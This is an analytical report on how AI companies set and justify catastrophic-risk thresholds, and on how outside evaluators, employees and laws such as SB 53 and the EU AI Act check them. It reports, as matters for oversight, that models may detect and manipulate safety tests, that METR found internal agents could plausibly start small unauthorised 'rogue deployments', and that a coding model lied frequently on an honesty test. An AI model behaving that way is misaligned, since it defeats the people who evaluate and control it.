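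*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* illustrates the difficulty. Anthropic had judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, and the outside reviewers agreed based on the public evidence. But most of that evidence was expert opinion, possibly from fewer than ten people, and only three experts had assessed the model's help with chemical weapons.

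The reviewers also questioned an automated test in which the model had to design RNA sequences. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task, and Anthropic pays comparable researchers about $150 to $250 an hour. The model's budget was one million tokens (the pieces of text it reads and writes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, and they couldn't tell whether the model would have scored higher with a larger budget. They had confirmed that Anthropic's conclusion was reasonable given its account of the evidence, but they had not reproduced that evidence.

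Low scores are also weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being tested. Anthropic warns that AI systems may increasingly be able to do this and to manipulate the tests.

Anthropic keeps a public list of old versions of its policy, most with the changes marked. Readers can easily see what changed, but the quality of the reasons varies. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote a paragraph explaining why steady overall progress wouldn't count as crossing its AI research threshold, even if AI was making up for a slowdown elsewhere. The changelog has only a phrase about the revised novel-weapons threshold.

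That revision deserved a thorough defence. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged in August that its models might significantly help the relevant threat actors, which was the old wording, but said they did not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz thought replacing scarce experts was a reasonable main scenario, but worried about considering only that one.

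### How the policies score

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined the policies of twelve companies far more systematically in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*. The researchers, who work at the AI risk organisation SaferAI, drew up 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One researcher scored the sections on identifying, analysing and treating risks, another scored governance, and two more checked all 780 scores. The team published its reasons and supporting quotations for each score, so its work is easy to review.

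In the latest version of the study, Anthropic has the highest overall score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, and the median was 18%. The assessment covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so it predates the risk reports Anthropic introduced in 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* welcomes those reports for increasing transparency but notes that they still rely largely on what the company says about itself.

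Risk analysis, which includes how companies set and justify thresholds, was the weakest area. OpenAI scored 28%, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each scored 21%, and the median was 17%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 28% on risk analysis, the same as OpenAI. So companies could greatly improve their governance by copying each other, but someone would still have to develop better ways to justify thresholds.

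Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Stelling and colleagues argue that a company without a stated limit still sets one implicitly when it chooses its safeguards, and that outsiders struggle to scrutinise an implicit limit. A stated limit would also make it obvious when the company relaxed its standards.

These scores are a rough measure of how fully each company's written policy covers certain commitments. The researchers acknowledge that a policy can score well even if its thresholds are badly placed, and they had to judge what counts as "partially" or "moderately" meeting a criterion. They also disclose that SaferAI had helped to write the policy of G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates that came third.

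The Future of Life Institute reached a similar conclusion when it compared company policies from 2025. It found that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had explained how it defined its thresholds, and that Google DeepMind had left out the details of its analysis. Anthropic had at least admitted that it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold". The Institute also found no clear link between specific tests and the thresholds set by Anthropic or OpenAI.

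xAI, the developer of the Grok models, shows why numbers alone don't solve the problem. The Institute reports that xAI set a limit on dishonesty of less than 1 in 2 on a public test called MASK. Anyone with access to the model can check whether it meets this limit. But a model that lied 49% of the time would pass, and xAI didn't connect the limit to any particular way of causing harm, or to safeguards that would follow if a model exceeded it.

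Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments without clear justification. For example, xAI's draft policy included specific capability thresholds, but the final version, from August 2025, omitted them. Grok 4, released the month before, had exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyber abilities. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether xAI dropped the thresholds for a good reason, such as learning that its tests were too easy, or to avoid an inconvenient result.

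### Eleven months without biological filters

A company could pass all four tests and still be wrong about its safeguards. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that the filters meant to stop its models from helping with biological weapons had not run on its human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. The Next Web reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these filters, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, many without any screening that could have stopped someone who wanted to make a known weapon.

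The cause was a software flag intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the traffic never reached the systems Anthropic used to look for misuse.

Nobody could have found this by reading the published policy. Anthropic had listed the filters as part of ASL-3, and outsiders who attacked the public product would have found them working. Some contractors presumably noticed that the models answered questions the public versions refused, but had no obvious reason to think this was a mistake. Anthropic had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

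After finding the gap, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything people had written on the platforms during those months. Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming, in which people try to provoke dangerous answers so the company can fix them. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk.

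This is fairly reassuring, but the disclosure has enough detail for an outsider to find a weak point. Anthropic acknowledged that a threat actor could probably have been hired for a red-teaming role at one of its vendors. Such a person's questions would have looked like part of the job. If 5 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts came from someone with bad intentions, and Anthropic drew its sample of 30 from that group, it would have missed all 5 about two times in three. Reading all 378 would have been better, and would have added little work to a search of 133 million exchanges.

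Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and wrote that the discovery made other, similar problems more likely. Mowshowitz agreed that this was the right concern. If someone claimed to have got past the filters, he would think it quite likely that they had found a route with no filters rather than tricked the filters. A company that measures only how well its filters resist tricks will miss such routes.

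Anthropic did disclose the failure, in far more detail than it had to. But a company that never looks for such gaps, or keeps quiet about them, can appear safer than one that publishes them, which gives companies an incentive not to look or disclose.

### When is secrecy justified?

Besides the danger of helping terrorists, companies have another good reason to keep some evidence secret. Published test questions may end up in a later model's training data, which can ruin the test. The Next Web reports that one of Anthropic's mechanisms for keeping material out of its training data failed repeatedly and some evaluations got in.

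These reasons apply to the contents of a test, but not to the number of participants or the date when the company set the cut-off. They also don't usually prevent a company from describing the danger in general terms. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta publishes the scenarios it worries about but withholds the details of how someone could carry them out.

A company can show an outside reviewer evidence that is too dangerous to publish. For Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* (2025), METR saw all the redacted text and commented on whether the redactions were appropriate. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review but did neither. Reviewers can therefore publish an assessment of secret evidence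 without revealing it, although readers have to trust the reviewer.

Companies can also redact more than they need to. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal documents and had it review the section on misalignment in the August report. Claude objected that Anthropic had completely redacted one of the most informative incidents about whether its models were aligned, and argued that the company could have published an abstract version. Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

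Commercial secrecy is harder to judge. In the pilot report, Anthropic withheld sensitive business information where it saw no public benefit large enough to justify publication. That principle is reasonable, but applying it means weighing the company's interests against everyone else's, and the company is badly placed to do this alone. It might fairly withhold a training method that was very expensive to develop, but not a test result just because publishing it would embarrass the company or delay a sale.

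### Immature science and the need for flexibility

Companies also say that the science is too young for precise thresholds. This is true, and nobody should expect Anthropic or OpenAI to derive a biological cut-off as confidently as an engineer calculates the load on a bridge. But immature science only explains why the evidence is weak; it doesn't justify withholding it. If anything, a company that is unsure of its method has more to gain from letting others look for mistakes. For example, Anthropic's February 2026 finding on AI research rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). Readers who know that can decide how much weight to give the finding.

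Weak science can also hide a decision about values. A company that can't estimate a risk to within a factor of ten still has to decide whether to act on the high estimate or the low one, and it can explain that choice without waiting for better science.

The argument for flexibility is strongest when it concerns tests. Models improve quickly, so a company that promised in January to use a particular test may learn nothing from it by June, because every new model gets nearly full marks. Mowshowitz points out that if companies could never relax a rule, they could never risk adopting a strict one. GovAI similarly thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it wouldn't follow.

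But a company that replaces a test can still write down the new cut-off before running it, even if only a day earlier. It can also explain why the old test was inadequate and report how the latest model would have done on it. The need for flexibility therefore doesn't justify moving a cut-off after seeing the score, or changing a threshold without giving a reason.

Mowshowitz expects AI companies to redraw or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He also expects them to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it is technically below. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly made good release decisions so far, but that they should need a much stronger reason to change a rule when a model is about to break it. If his predictions are right, the published thresholds are a poor guide to what the companies will do, and an outsider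 who proves that a model has crossed one may only prompt the company to rewrite it.

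## Which employees and invited reviewers can challenge a company's judgement?

Anthropic needs its board's approval to change a risk threshold. At OpenAI, the chief executive's approval is enough unless the board steps in. Google doesn't name the people who decide. Outsiders have no vote at any of the three companies, but a few now see a great deal of private evidence and can publish their opinion of it.

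### Who decides inside each company

The table is based on the published policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "RSO" is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, and "the Trust" is its Long-Term Benefit Trust.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose a change to a threshold | Chief executive and RSO | Not specified | Not specified |
| Approve the change | Board, after consulting the Trust | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review it |
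| Judge whether a model has crossed | Chief executive and RSO | Safety Advisory Group, but the chief executive or a delegate has the final say | Not specified |
| Accept the residual risk | Chief executive and RSO | Chief executive or a delegate | An unnamed "governance function" |
| Overrule these judgements | Nobody named, but the board and the Trust must approve a report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Board | Nobody named |

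Anthropic's RSO proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves models under it and receives complaints that the company has broken it. One advantage is that somebody knows the whole policy and can't blame a lapse on another department. But the person receiving the complaints is also the one whose reading of the policy is most likely to need checking.

For an ordinary risk report, Anthropic's experts write a draft and ask colleagues to look for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then approve the report and decide what to train or release. They send the report, their decision and the colleagues' written criticisms to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only after deciding. Directors can normally replace a chief executive, but Anthropic doesn't ask them to vote on whether a model has crossed a threshold.

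OpenAI gives its board a more explicit power to reverse a decision or order a different course. A board committee on safety and security can also review decisions and demand reports. Below the board, the chief executive has most of the power and can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without it, and OpenAI says the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive or a delegate appoints the group's members for one-year terms and decides whether to reappoint them, so a member who kept objecting could lose their seat within a year.

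The chief executive can override OpenAI's advisory group, but advice from senior colleagues who know the evidence is awkward to ignore. Any employee can request a summary of what the group recommended, with some limits for highly sensitive information, so staff could notice an override. OpenAI doesn't promise the public the same summary.

Google's framework has one short paragraph on governance, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews and a procedure for escalating problems. The unnamed governance function can allow a small release, for example to a few trusted testers, without the usual assessment of the model's dangerous capabilities. Google may well have a careful process, but an outsider can't tell whether the people who accept a risk are also responsible for selling the product.

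### When must Anthropic call in an outsider?

Anthropic must obtain an external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version couldn't meaningfully judge whether to agree with it. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the company's threshold for automated AI research. The chief executive, the RSO, the board or the Trust can each decide that the redactions are heavy enough to require a review.

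Under the first condition, if Anthropic wrongly concludes that its models are below the threshold, it has no obligation to let anyone check. Anthropic concluded in August 2026 that its models were below the threshold, so the rule didn't require the review in which METR found a crossing plausible, but Anthropic invited METR anyway. The rule also wouldn't require a review of a model that crossed only a biological threshold, however much of the evidence Anthropic withheld.

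The Trust can partly make up for this. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of all or part of any risk report, whatever the executives have concluded. The review can be public or private. The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers, and Anthropic consults the board about them.

Anthropic's reviewers need experience of testing for dangerous capabilities and some reason to be candid. For example, Anthropic says a team shouldn't depend entirely on AI companies continuing to work with it. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their managers also can't be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there.

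Anthropic asks reviewers whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound, where they disagree with it and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. Reviewers also judge the redactions, including whether any of the redacted material matters to a disagreement. They see everything except what Anthropic has to withhold for legal reasons, though Anthropic may split the report between several reviewers. They can publish any criticism that doesn't disclose confidential information, including criticism of how Anthropic treated them.

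The review usually comes too late to affect the decision it examines. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. The chief executive and the RSO have approved the report by then, so an objection could arrive five weeks after the decision. Anthropic wants to move towards finishing external reviews before the board and the Trust review the report, but hasn't promised to.

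A late review can still improve the report. In May 2026, METR (2026) published its original criticism of the February report's section on AI research, along with an updated review that accounted for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. It had also reviewed two versions of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covered the later version's argument and the redactions Anthropic planned for the public text.

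The May review exposed a gap in the rules on redaction. Anthropic had left some private evidence out of the report, so METR had no specific redactions to comment on, and METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* did not assess whether leaving the evidence out was appropriate. Anthropic now promises to disclose every redaction in a public report, but that promise doesn't cover evidence it never included in the report.

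Anthropic also commissions an outside check about once a year on whether it has followed its own policy. This check covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic doesn't explain the restriction, but procedure is much easier to audit, since anyone with the records can establish whether a risk report came out on time and whether the right people approved it. Judging whether the risk was low takes different expertise, and Anthropic leaves that to its external reviewers. In a year without an external review, Anthropic could follow every step correctly and pass the annual check even if it had misjudged the risk.

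### Does anyone ask reviewers where the line should be?

None of the three companies' policies provides for outside reviewers to judge where a threshold is set. Anthropic's reviewers examine a risk report, in which the company applies its thresholds. At OpenAI, outside organisations may test a model's capabilities or safeguards, and independent experts may comment on the evidence that goes to the Safety Advisory Group, but OpenAI decides in each case whether to involve them. Google consults experts on how close a model is to a threshold. In the water-supply example, these people would help decide whether the model reached the pump controllers often enough, but the companies would not ask them whether 0.1 percentage points was too much risk.

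A reviewer at Anthropic could still recommend a lower threshold as a way of reducing risk. The Trust could also ask for a review of one part of a report. The August 2026 report has sections on the revised thresholds for AI research and novel weapons, so under the existing policy the Trust could have asked a biologist to examine the new weapons threshold.

Reviewers are better placed to contest the factual claims behind a threshold, such as Anthropic's claim about scarce specialists, than to decide how much risk the public should accept. METR is good at measuring what models can do, but this gives it no special authority over that decision, so it would be a mistake to leave the whole question to reviewers.

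### What METR agreed to in 2026

METR's power to contest a judgement depends on the terms of each engagement, and these varied a good deal within one year.

From February to March 2026, METR studied whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which the agents would run without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against attempts to stop it. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model, including the model's raw reasoning, and METR wrote a private report for each company before the public one.

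In September, METR (2026) published a short assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1's ability to do AI research. The assessment relied mostly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests of its own.

The two autumn reviews of Anthropic's August report differed in depth. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". METR spent weeks gathering its own evidence inside the company for the review of AI research.

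| Engagement | Access | Company's power over the text | What readers learn about redactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-company study, spring | Internal models with raw reasoning, private information | Could redact or anonymise its own information, but not block the report | METR noted only those it considered highly relevant to its conclusions |
| Mythos 5.1 assessment, September | 10 business days with the model, including its reasoning, plus company data | Could review and edit the text before METR signed it off | Not stated |
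| Misalignment review, October | Internal risk report only | Could redact or veto | METR stated that there were none |
| AI research review and assessment, November | Private risk report, staff interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact private information | METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them |

Even if a company never uses its veto, reviewers who know it can block their work have a reason to soften it in advance, and readers would not be able to tell. METR made minor changes to the October review after feedback from Anthropic, but reported that none altered its conclusions. That is reassuring about this review, though readers have to take METR's word for it.

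If METR had not had the right to disclose redactions, readers of its November assessment would have seen little evidence for a strong conclusion and might have thought METR careless. Instead they know that Anthropic had most of the best evidence removed, and can decide how far to trust METR about what they can't see. But METR found some of the redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

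In the spring study, a company could leave without any public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information. METR names four participants, but readers can't know whether any others left. If companies with embarrassing results are more likely to leave, the published findings will make the industry look safer than it is.

METR acknowledges that it needs good working relationships with companies, and that this affected how readily it objected to redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. METR stands by its conclusions. But readers can't learn from the report which of the four companies was the most careless, and that comparison might have put more pressure on the companies than anything METR published.

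Money seems to be a smaller problem than access, because an evaluator that takes no fees can still lose its access if it annoys the company. METR carried out the September assessment under an unpaid agreement, although companies give it access to models and the tokens needed to run them.

Government evaluators face a similar difficulty where no law entitles them to test a model. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. It and its British counterpart, now called the AI Security Institute, planned to give the companies feedback on safety. In the announcement, the US institute didn't say whether a company could edit or block the findings, which matters most to anyone relying on them.

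Evaluators also need to keep their questions secret, because when they test a model through the company's own interface, the company can read the questions and could train its next model on them. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a trial in August in which AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini with questions that Google couldn't see. The two sides agreed on redactions to the code and used hardware that certifies what software it is running, so neither saw the other's secrets. Part of the setup still depended on trusting Google. If the method matures, it would be much harder for a company to prepare a model for a particular test.

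### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier AI company give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

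Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that this access had begun for a team from METR. The team's six members use company equipment and work in Anthropic's offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require them to redact some sensitive information. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

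This arrangement improves on a review of a finished report because a reviewer who sees only the report can find faults in its argument but can't easily discover what it omits. Someone with access to internal systems might have noticed, for example, that biological filters weren't running on the feedback platforms. Access doesn't guarantee this, since Anthropic's own employees had access and missed the problem for eleven months. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said that evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat.

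SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, a month before the announcement, that METR could not do the job. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw if its employees had to be as independent as the law requires financial auditors to be. The essay also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

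The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank can't remove its supervisors because it dislikes their findings, whereas Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators voluntarily and could end that commitment. The comparison with banking therefore describes what Amodei wants better than what Anthropic has set up. Amodei now proposes requiring embedded evaluators by law, apparently accepting that voluntary access isn't enough.

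METR's November review challenged Anthropic's public position, which shows that an invited reviewer can disagree with the company. The review was a useful check even though METR had no formal power. Concern about reviewers' independence is still reasonable. Anthropic had chosen to invite METR and was willing to be embarrassed, and nobody yet knows what would happen if METR's finding threatened a major release.

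Other companies have promised less. Anthropic and the other signatories of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could presumably keep that pledge by giving an evaluator a few weeks to test a model through an ordinary interface.

### Employees who disagree

Employees often know more than any evaluator, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have a channel for their complaints. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a possible breach of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who doesn't report to the RSO. A board member can receive complaints about the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate, to protect the person from retaliation and to update the board on reports every quarter, including those it couldn't substantiate. It must tell the board promptly about a confirmed breach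 that creates a material safety risk, but can choose whether to tell the public.

OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about possible violations of its framework or about how the company carries it out. It promises to investigate these concerns and correct confirmed problems. The paragraph on governance in Google's framework doesn't mention a channel for complaints.

These channels are mainly for people who think the company has broken its rules. An Anthropic employee who thinks a warning should come before the pace of AI progress has doubled isn't reporting a breach, and would do better to criticise the draft risk report, since the board and the Trust receive the criticisms. At least 200 employees also see the final report without redactions, and can object if they think the public version hides too much. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the unredacted version to all staff with regular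 clearance. It narrowed the group because some information was highly sensitive and the company was growing.

An employee can also take a concern outside the company. Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns publicly. But they must still protect confidential information, and it isn't always obvious whether a safety concern includes any.

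On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said that an investigation had found violations of its rules on sensitive information, and it denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

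The researchers reject that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and answered that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, all three said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A researcher might have permission to talk to an evaluator and still pass on something the company hadn't cleared. To judge between the accounts, an outsider would need to see what OpenAI's rules allowed staff to tell METR and what the three told it.

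Whichever account is right, the case could make evaluators' work harder. METR's assessment of Anthropic drew partly on staff interviews, which are only useful if people answer candidly. An employee at any AI company who has read about the dismissals might check with a lawyer before replying to an evaluator, or not reply at all. A company could reduce this fear by writing down in advance what staff may share with evaluators, and by letting staff raise concerns with them directly. Giving evaluators employee-like access also helps, because they can then look up some of the evidence themselves, without anyone risking a job to volunteer it.

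## What can governments, courts and the public force a company to change?

New state laws in the US let officials punish an AI company for breaking its own safety policy, but not for having a weak one. The European Union can order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model. It gained that power only in August 2026, and by late November its only public action had been to ask questions. Members of the public can complain to officials, but they mostly can't start a legal challenge to a threshold themselves.

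| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When does it apply? | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | From January 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 2028 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Must the company publish its thresholds? | It must publish how it defines and assesses them | Much as in California | Much as in California | The AI Office gets the full version, the public at most a summary |
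| Must it justify them? | Only when it materially changes its framework | Much as in California, though new rules could ask for more | Much as in California | Yes, if it has signed the Code |
| Can an authority reject them? | No | Not expressly | No | In effect, by ordering safeguards or a withdrawal |
| Can outsiders start a challenge? | They can report incidents, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties | No private lawsuits | Officials enforce the law | Businesses that build on a model can file a formal complaint |
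| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation | Higher for repeat violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Following a policy you wrote yourself

SB 53 applies most strictly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10^26 operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for catastrophic risk. The Attorney General could sue a company that left thresholds out. But a company doesn't have to explain why it based a threshold on helping novices rather than trained microbiologists, and no official can reject a threshold for being too high.

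A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. It must therefore explain why it changed a threshold, but not why it chose the original one. The law sets no standard for the justification, so a company can weaken a commitment and give only a brief explanation.

Requiring a company to follow its own policy can still be useful. In its Frontier Governance Framework, which is its official framework under SB 53, OpenAI writes that it judges models against levels of performance "pre-determined" to indicate that a model may have crossed a risk threshold. If OpenAI changed one of these levels after seeing a model's score, it would arguably be breaking the law as well as its own policy. Outsiders couldn't easily detect the change, but the Attorney General could demand the records.

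However, this kind of duty penalises specific promises, which gives companies a legal reason to remove numbers from their frameworks. Suppose two companies face the water-supply risk from earlier. The first promises not to release a model that reaches the pump controllers in at least 10 of 50 attempts unless its filters stop 95% of dangerous requests. The second promises only "appropriate safeguards". Each then releases a model that succeeds in 14 of 50 attempts. The first company's filters stop 94% of dangerous requests, and the second's stop 60%. The first company could be fined for breaking its framework, while the second company's much more dangerous release is probably legal.

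In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks broken safety promises, Gallagher reports that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework shortly before SB 53 took effect, instead of using its Responsible Scaling Policy. The framework defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed policy remains voluntary. Gallagher considers this a way of minimising commitments.

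There is a more innocent explanation for having two documents. OpenAI has two as well, and points out that its voluntary framework may define catastrophic risk differently from the law and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. But the effect is the same whatever the motive. When Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, it was changing the voluntary document, so SB 53 presumably didn't oblige it to give reasons. (It gave some anyway.)

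SB 53 also bans companies from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, wherever those statements appear, including in voluntary policies. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt.

SB 53 may also cover fewer models than its supporters expected. A company's framework only has to apply to "frontier models", which the law defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Jared Kaplan has said that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with less. If his figures include fine-tuning, SB 53 doesn't require Anthropic's framework to cover those models, however capable they are. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower. California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definition.

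### What New York and Illinois add

Governor Hochul signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. The act brings New York closer to California's approach but gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services the power to write rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The office will share enforcement with the state attorney general, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, written before the final amendments, the office was expected to publish yearly compliance reports, and private citizens could not sue.

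California's emergency office can make rules only on whether federal incident-reporting rules can stand in for the state's. Under existing law, New York's office might be able to write a rule requiring a company to show how it derived a threshold. It is unclear whether the office will try, or whether a court would let it.

Illinois will require outside audits of large frontier AI developers under SB 315, which Governor Pritzker signed on 7 July 2026 (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an audit start a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). From then on, a large developer must hire a third party each year for "an independent audit of compliance" with the statute's section on frameworks (statute quoted by DLA Piper, 2026).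 The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents and must report whether the developer substantially complied, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The law also has requirements for publishing the results (bill summary in LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

An auditor with that access could catch a company that skipped a promised test. But the audit covers only compliance, as does Anthropic's yearly check on its own procedures. Gallagher expects that Anthropic would pass an audit of its compliance framework because the document is so easy to follow.

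### Did OpenAI break its own framework?

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 with several releases. The first accusation concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released in February 2026 and the first that OpenAI classified as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for safeguards against misaligned behaviour, such as deception and sabotage, in models with that rating. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

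OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only when a model could also operate independently for long periods, and that GPT-5.3-Codex could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). It also had no definitive test of long-range independence and was relying on proxies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, thought the wording wasn't ambiguous. Gallagher reports that Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler took the same view.

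If the wording really was ambiguous, OpenAI should have clarified it before a model reached the threshold. A company that interprets its own rule after the rule becomes burdensome is much like one that picks a test cut-off after seeing the score. Under SB 53, though, a court could in principle decide what the wording meant.

The September accusation is simpler. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, sets risk tiers from one to three for cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control, and takes an exploratory approach to harmful manipulation. The Midas Project found no tiers in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and counted at least three violations. OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

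OpenAI has a possible defence in the text. It promises to estimate risks using tiers only "where appropriate and practicable", and it calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. The omission also matters little for cyber and CBRN, because the top two tiers are nearly identical to High and Critical, which OpenAI did report.

The omission of loss of control is harder to excuse. The Preparedness Framework has no equivalent category, so readers can't work out the missing tier from the published results. SB 53 requires a company to summarise the assessments it carried out under its framework, along with their results, by the time it releases a model. If OpenAI assessed loss of control, it should have published a summary. If it didn't, it needs to explain why an assessment wasn't practicable for a model it had just declared Critical for cyber. The Midas Project's case looks fairly strong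 on this point, though the violation would be modest compared with what SB 53 is meant to prevent.

No official has announced a finding on either accusation. In February the Attorney General's office told Fortune that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation. Three violations would cost OpenAI at most $3 million, and Gallagher doubts that such penalties deter a company valued at $730 billion.

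The Midas Project has made similar complaints about other companies. Google had promised new evaluations for any update with a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google at first said that its existing evaluations applied, and later that it had done additional ones. In 2025, before SB 53 was in force, xAI published a limit of 50% on how often its models could lie on the MASK test. One week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a coding model.

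### Europe asks for reasons

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This is a duty to control the risk itself, so a company can breach it while fully following its own policy. The Act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, which companies may sign to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

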